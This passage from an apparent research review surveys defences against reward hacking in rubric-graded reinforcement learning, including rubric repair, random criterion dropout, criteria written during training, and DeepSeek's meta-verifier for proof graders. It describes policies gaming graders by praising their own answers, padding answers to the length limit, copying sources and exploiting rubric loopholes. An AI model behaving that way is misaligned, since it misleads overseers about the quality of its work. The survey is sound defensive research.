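The method works well only if the attacker writes a real answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the criteria but didn't try to fail the task, though that version also skipped the quality judge. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so they give a policy few extra items to pad its answers with.

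Three small policies trained with the repaired rubrics beat those trained with other generated rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons. With the seven-billion-parameter policy, Zhang and colleagues' rubrics gave a higher win rate against a standard model (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led when win rates were adjusted for answer length (33.6% against 31.9%). The researchers call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They compared finished policies, so the results don't show whether hacking began later or did less damage.

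RubricArmor's accuracy on one set of mathematics pairs was 83.3%, up from 70.6% for the first drafts. But the better answer in that benchmark is the objectively correct one, so a rubric can do well just by checking the result. Testing for false positives would require a different attack, in which the attacker writes a solution with the right answer but no valid derivation. The quality judge might not count that as a serious failure if the task is only to "find x", so a developer would have to state in the task that the solution must justify its answer.

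The attacker, quality judge and repair model are also the same language model with different instructions. If that model can't detect a certain kind of mathematical flaw, it will neither exploit the flaw nor repair the rubric against it.

### Criteria against known tricks

Some tricks become obvious only when a policy starts training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, noticed policies praising their own answers. For example, a policy might introduce its advice as "the most relevant", and the grader would often accept this claim.

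He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw the same thing when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. In response, they added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of strange additions such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete.

Failing any of these criteria removes the whole reward, because an answer earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that praises itself therefore earns nothing, as does one with a listed pitfall under the veto in *V-Rubrics*. The all-or-nothing reward gave a score of 58.1 on the researchers' benchmark, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the share of criteria met. (They report 55.7 for an even mixture of the two, but its three category scores average only 52.8.) The benchmark also gives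 credit only when an answer meets every criterion, which favours a policy trained that way. On hard mathematics problems, this reward could be zero for every attempt in a group, which would give GRPO no learning signal.

He and colleagues also trained the grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini. They report that the trained grader was harder to exploit and that the two criteria solved the problem completely, but they support both claims with examples rather than counts of how often the policy cheated.

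A list of known tricks doesn't protect against new ones. In the CHERRL experiments, self-praise took more than 450 steps to become common, so a developer who compiled the list after a short trial run could easily have missed it.

For some criteria, a program can replace the language-model grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs wherever possible, and otherwise shows the grader only the material it needs for each criterion. In mathematics, the grader would still have to judge completeness, as in the logic experiments.

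### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, attribute reward hacking partly to rubrics that never change. Many rubrics share general criteria, such as "well-organized". A policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit for that criterion at every training step and on every question, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

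They first measured how much damage this does. They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on other questions from HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science). Both GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers.

In the medical run with the eight-billion-parameter policy, the scores from the reference grader and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The science run was worse. Its reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and late in the run every answer reached the length limit.

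Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. The reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ and $s_k$ are the usual weight and yes-or-no verdict for criterion $k$. The new term, $m_k$, is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it has dropped out. The grader still judges every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no grading cost.

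All attempts at a question must be scored on the same subset of criteria, so that identical attempts get equal scores. Suppose two identical attempts meet six of ten equally weighted criteria, but each is scored on its own random five. One draw might include four of the six, for a score of 0.8, and the other only two, for a score of 0.4. GRPO would then reinforce one attempt and discourage the other.

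Dropout makes the reward from any single criterion unreliable. Suppose one attempt gets its entire four-point lead over its group from one criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first lead is always either four or zero (a standard deviation of 2), while the second usually stays close to two (a standard deviation of 1). The researchers suggest that this noise slows shortcuts aimed at one criterion more than broad improvement. They present this as motivation, not as an established explanation.

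Dropping one criterion does little if a near-duplicate still rewards the same thing. One of the medical rubrics grades answers to a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. One rewards saying that the injury is rarer after age 5, another rewards explaining why, and the third rewards a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the point.

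If each of $r$ such criteria drops out independently with probability $f$, they all drop out together with probability $f^r$. With $f = 0.5$ and $r = 3$, that is 12.5%, so the policy can still earn some reward for the upper age limit at seven steps out of eight. Block Dropout treats the three criteria as a unit, which drops out 50% of the time. The researchers form these blocks before training by grouping criteria with similar wording.

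The table shows results for ordinary dropout with the eight-billion-parameter policies. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and wrong credits are the share of criteria that the training grader accepted but the reference grader rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Late score | Wrong credits | Science: peak | Late score | Wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
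| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Across three policy sizes, the largest late gains were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain is doubtful. A four-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout, but when the researchers repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1%. They repeated no other setting, so the differences between single runs elsewhere could also be partly chance. The science results are more convincing because all six dropout runs beat the corresponding run without dropout by at least 2.1 points.

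Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is over the same weak repeat. In the earlier pair of runs in that setting, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

**Dropout slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it.** Even with half the criteria dropped, the larger science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak. This makes sense because a shortcut still raises the reward on average. Extending the larger runs to two full passes through the training questions didn't close the gap between the policies with and without dropout.

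Dropout also did little to raise the larger medical policy's peak. A developer with a reference grader would do about as well by training without dropout and stopping near step 240. Dropout is more useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop, or who has only a rough signal such as the self-internalisation gap.

Medical scores late in training were above the baseline when 20% to 50% of the criteria were dropped, but slightly below it when 60% were dropped, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts also did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, and may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

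Rubric Dropout suits long rubrics. The rubrics in these runs averaged about 30 criteria in medicine and 27 in science, but mathematical rubrics are often much shorter. AutoRubric's average about 3.5 criteria, and Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three, so it could drop almost nothing from them. The Rubric Reward Model gives only an overall score, so to use dropout with it, a developer would have to delete criteria from the rubric before grading.

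Randomly dropping criteria is also risky in mathematics, where a single criterion may be the only protection against a serious flaw. If only one of five criteria catches a Miracle Step, and two of the five drop out at random, the flawed solution gets full marks 40% of the time.

### Writing new criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria that the rubric is missing, which dropout can't do. They compare the policy's current answers with those of an earlier version, either the untrained policy or the one from the previous step. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to a question and writes new criteria for any differences that the rubric doesn't cover. About eight new criteria usually remain after it merges duplicates.

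For example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing them could produce a criterion that distinguishes them.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of some criteria in the rubric and others missing from it. The error in the training update then satisfies

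$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le C \sum_{i\,\text{missing}} |w_i|$$

where $g$ is the direction in which a reward pushes the policy, $w_i$ is the weight of a missing criterion, and $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. But the argument assumes that the new criterion belongs in the true measure of quality and that the grader applies it correctly. A mistaken criterion would add a new error.

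The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by people. Some training questions were in mathematics, but the researchers measured rubric scores, preferences between answers and benchmark performance, which don't show whether unsound solutions became rarer.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an eight-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long reports. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the agent's reports and search results and writes new criteria that either reward useful information the rubric had missed or penalise bad habits. For instance, a new criterion can penalise copying passages word for word from sources, which the agent could do to make its citations look more accurate.

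To keep the rubric short, they discard any new criterion on which all the attempts get the same score, and keep those with the most varied scores. This reduces grading work, but it could also remove a penalty once it has worked. If none of the attempts copy any more, they all get the same score on the criterion against copying, so it is discarded. GPT-4.1 would then have to detect copying again if it returned.

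Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The final run took 27,000 GPU hours. The changing rubrics were only part of the training that produced this gain. The grader scored only the finished reports, not the reasoning behind them.

*CARE* (2026) separates two repairs that the other methods tend to combine. It rewrites a criterion when the policy has found a loophole in it, and adds a new one when the rubric doesn't cover the bad behaviour at all. Adding a criterion in the first case would leave the loophole open.

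Unlike RubricArmor, which is meant to anticipate what the policy will do, these methods all respond to what it has already done. They also depend on a model detecting the flaw. A model that compares two solutions to a mathematics problem may miss that one lacks a derivation, just as the grader did. As with AutoRubric, a gap shared by every attempt may also go undetected. Changing the rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, since a score of 0.7 may mean something different at step 500 than at step 100. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this in their tests by using a fixed set of questions and rubrics.

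### Checking the grader's reasons

The strongest test on mathematical reasoning is DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a grader for whole proofs and a policy that learned from the grader's scores. The same rubric applies to every problem and gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

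Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the grader learned to predict their scores. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's. Like the formula used to train the Rubric Reward Model, this reward doesn't depend on the grader's reasons, so a grader can reject a bad proof for a fault that doesn't exist and still earn full reward.

To prevent this, DeepSeek's researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the grader's analysis. It judges whether the faults in the analysis are real and whether they justify the score. Experts had rated a set of analyses for it to learn from. The grader's reward then became

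$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the grader correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 but bases that score on a nonexistent flaw, the meta-verifier can score the grader's analysis 0, and the grader then receives no reward.

The average quality of the grader's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's scores did not change. The check therefore seems mainly to have improved the reasons the grader gave for its scores. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the grader had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

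A policy gains most from faults that the grader overlooks, and the meta-verifier doesn't check for those. To catch more of them, the grader examines the same proof many times. If one reading has a 20% chance of catching a subtle error, eight independent readings have an 83% chance. But repeated readings by one model aren't fully independent, and more readings won't help with an error that the model can never detect.

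The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of it in the same format as the grader's. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof, and $R_Z$ measures how well the self-assessment matches that score and whether its reasons hold up. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy correctly identifies the flaw, and nothing if the policy calls the proof perfect. This rewards the policy for admitting mistakes, at least when the grader also finds them. If the policy knows of a flaw that the grader has missed, admitting it lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76.

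### Keeping the grader up to date

As the policy improves, it writes proofs whose errors are harder to find. DeepSeek's researchers use these proofs to retrain the grader, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed grader such as the Rubric Reward Model. In each cycle, they train the grader, then train the policy against it.

Each new proof needs a label, so the grader produces several independent analyses of it, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass these checks, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a fault that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

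This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two cycles, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But it could make a blind spot permanent, because a proof whose flaw is missed by every analysis gets a perfect score and becomes a training example for the next grader.

The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked its highest-scoring proofs, so these results don't depend on the grader's own assessment. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed 64 separate checks by the model. On the problems it didn't solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

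These results are good evidence that a policy can learn to write sound proofs by training against a proof grader. They don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed to resisting reward hacking, because the researchers didn't train a comparison policy without it. A large search also helped. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. Few developers could run that many analyses for every attempt during training.

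*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) develops both ideas further. It trains a 35-billion-parameter grader with a reward from a meta-verifier, which compares the grader's analysis with an expert's verdict. The trained grader reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if the proof passes every time. It graded proofs held back from training clearly better than GPT-5.5 did.

Requiring all eight readings to accept a proof makes it much harder for a flawed proof to pass, but it also rejects more sound ones. Suppose a single reading accepts a certain flawed proof half the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time. If the readings are independent, the flawed proof passes all eight only 0.4% of the time, but the sound proof fails at least one 34% of the time. In training, many sound proofs would then go unrewarded, perhaps most often those with unusual arguments.
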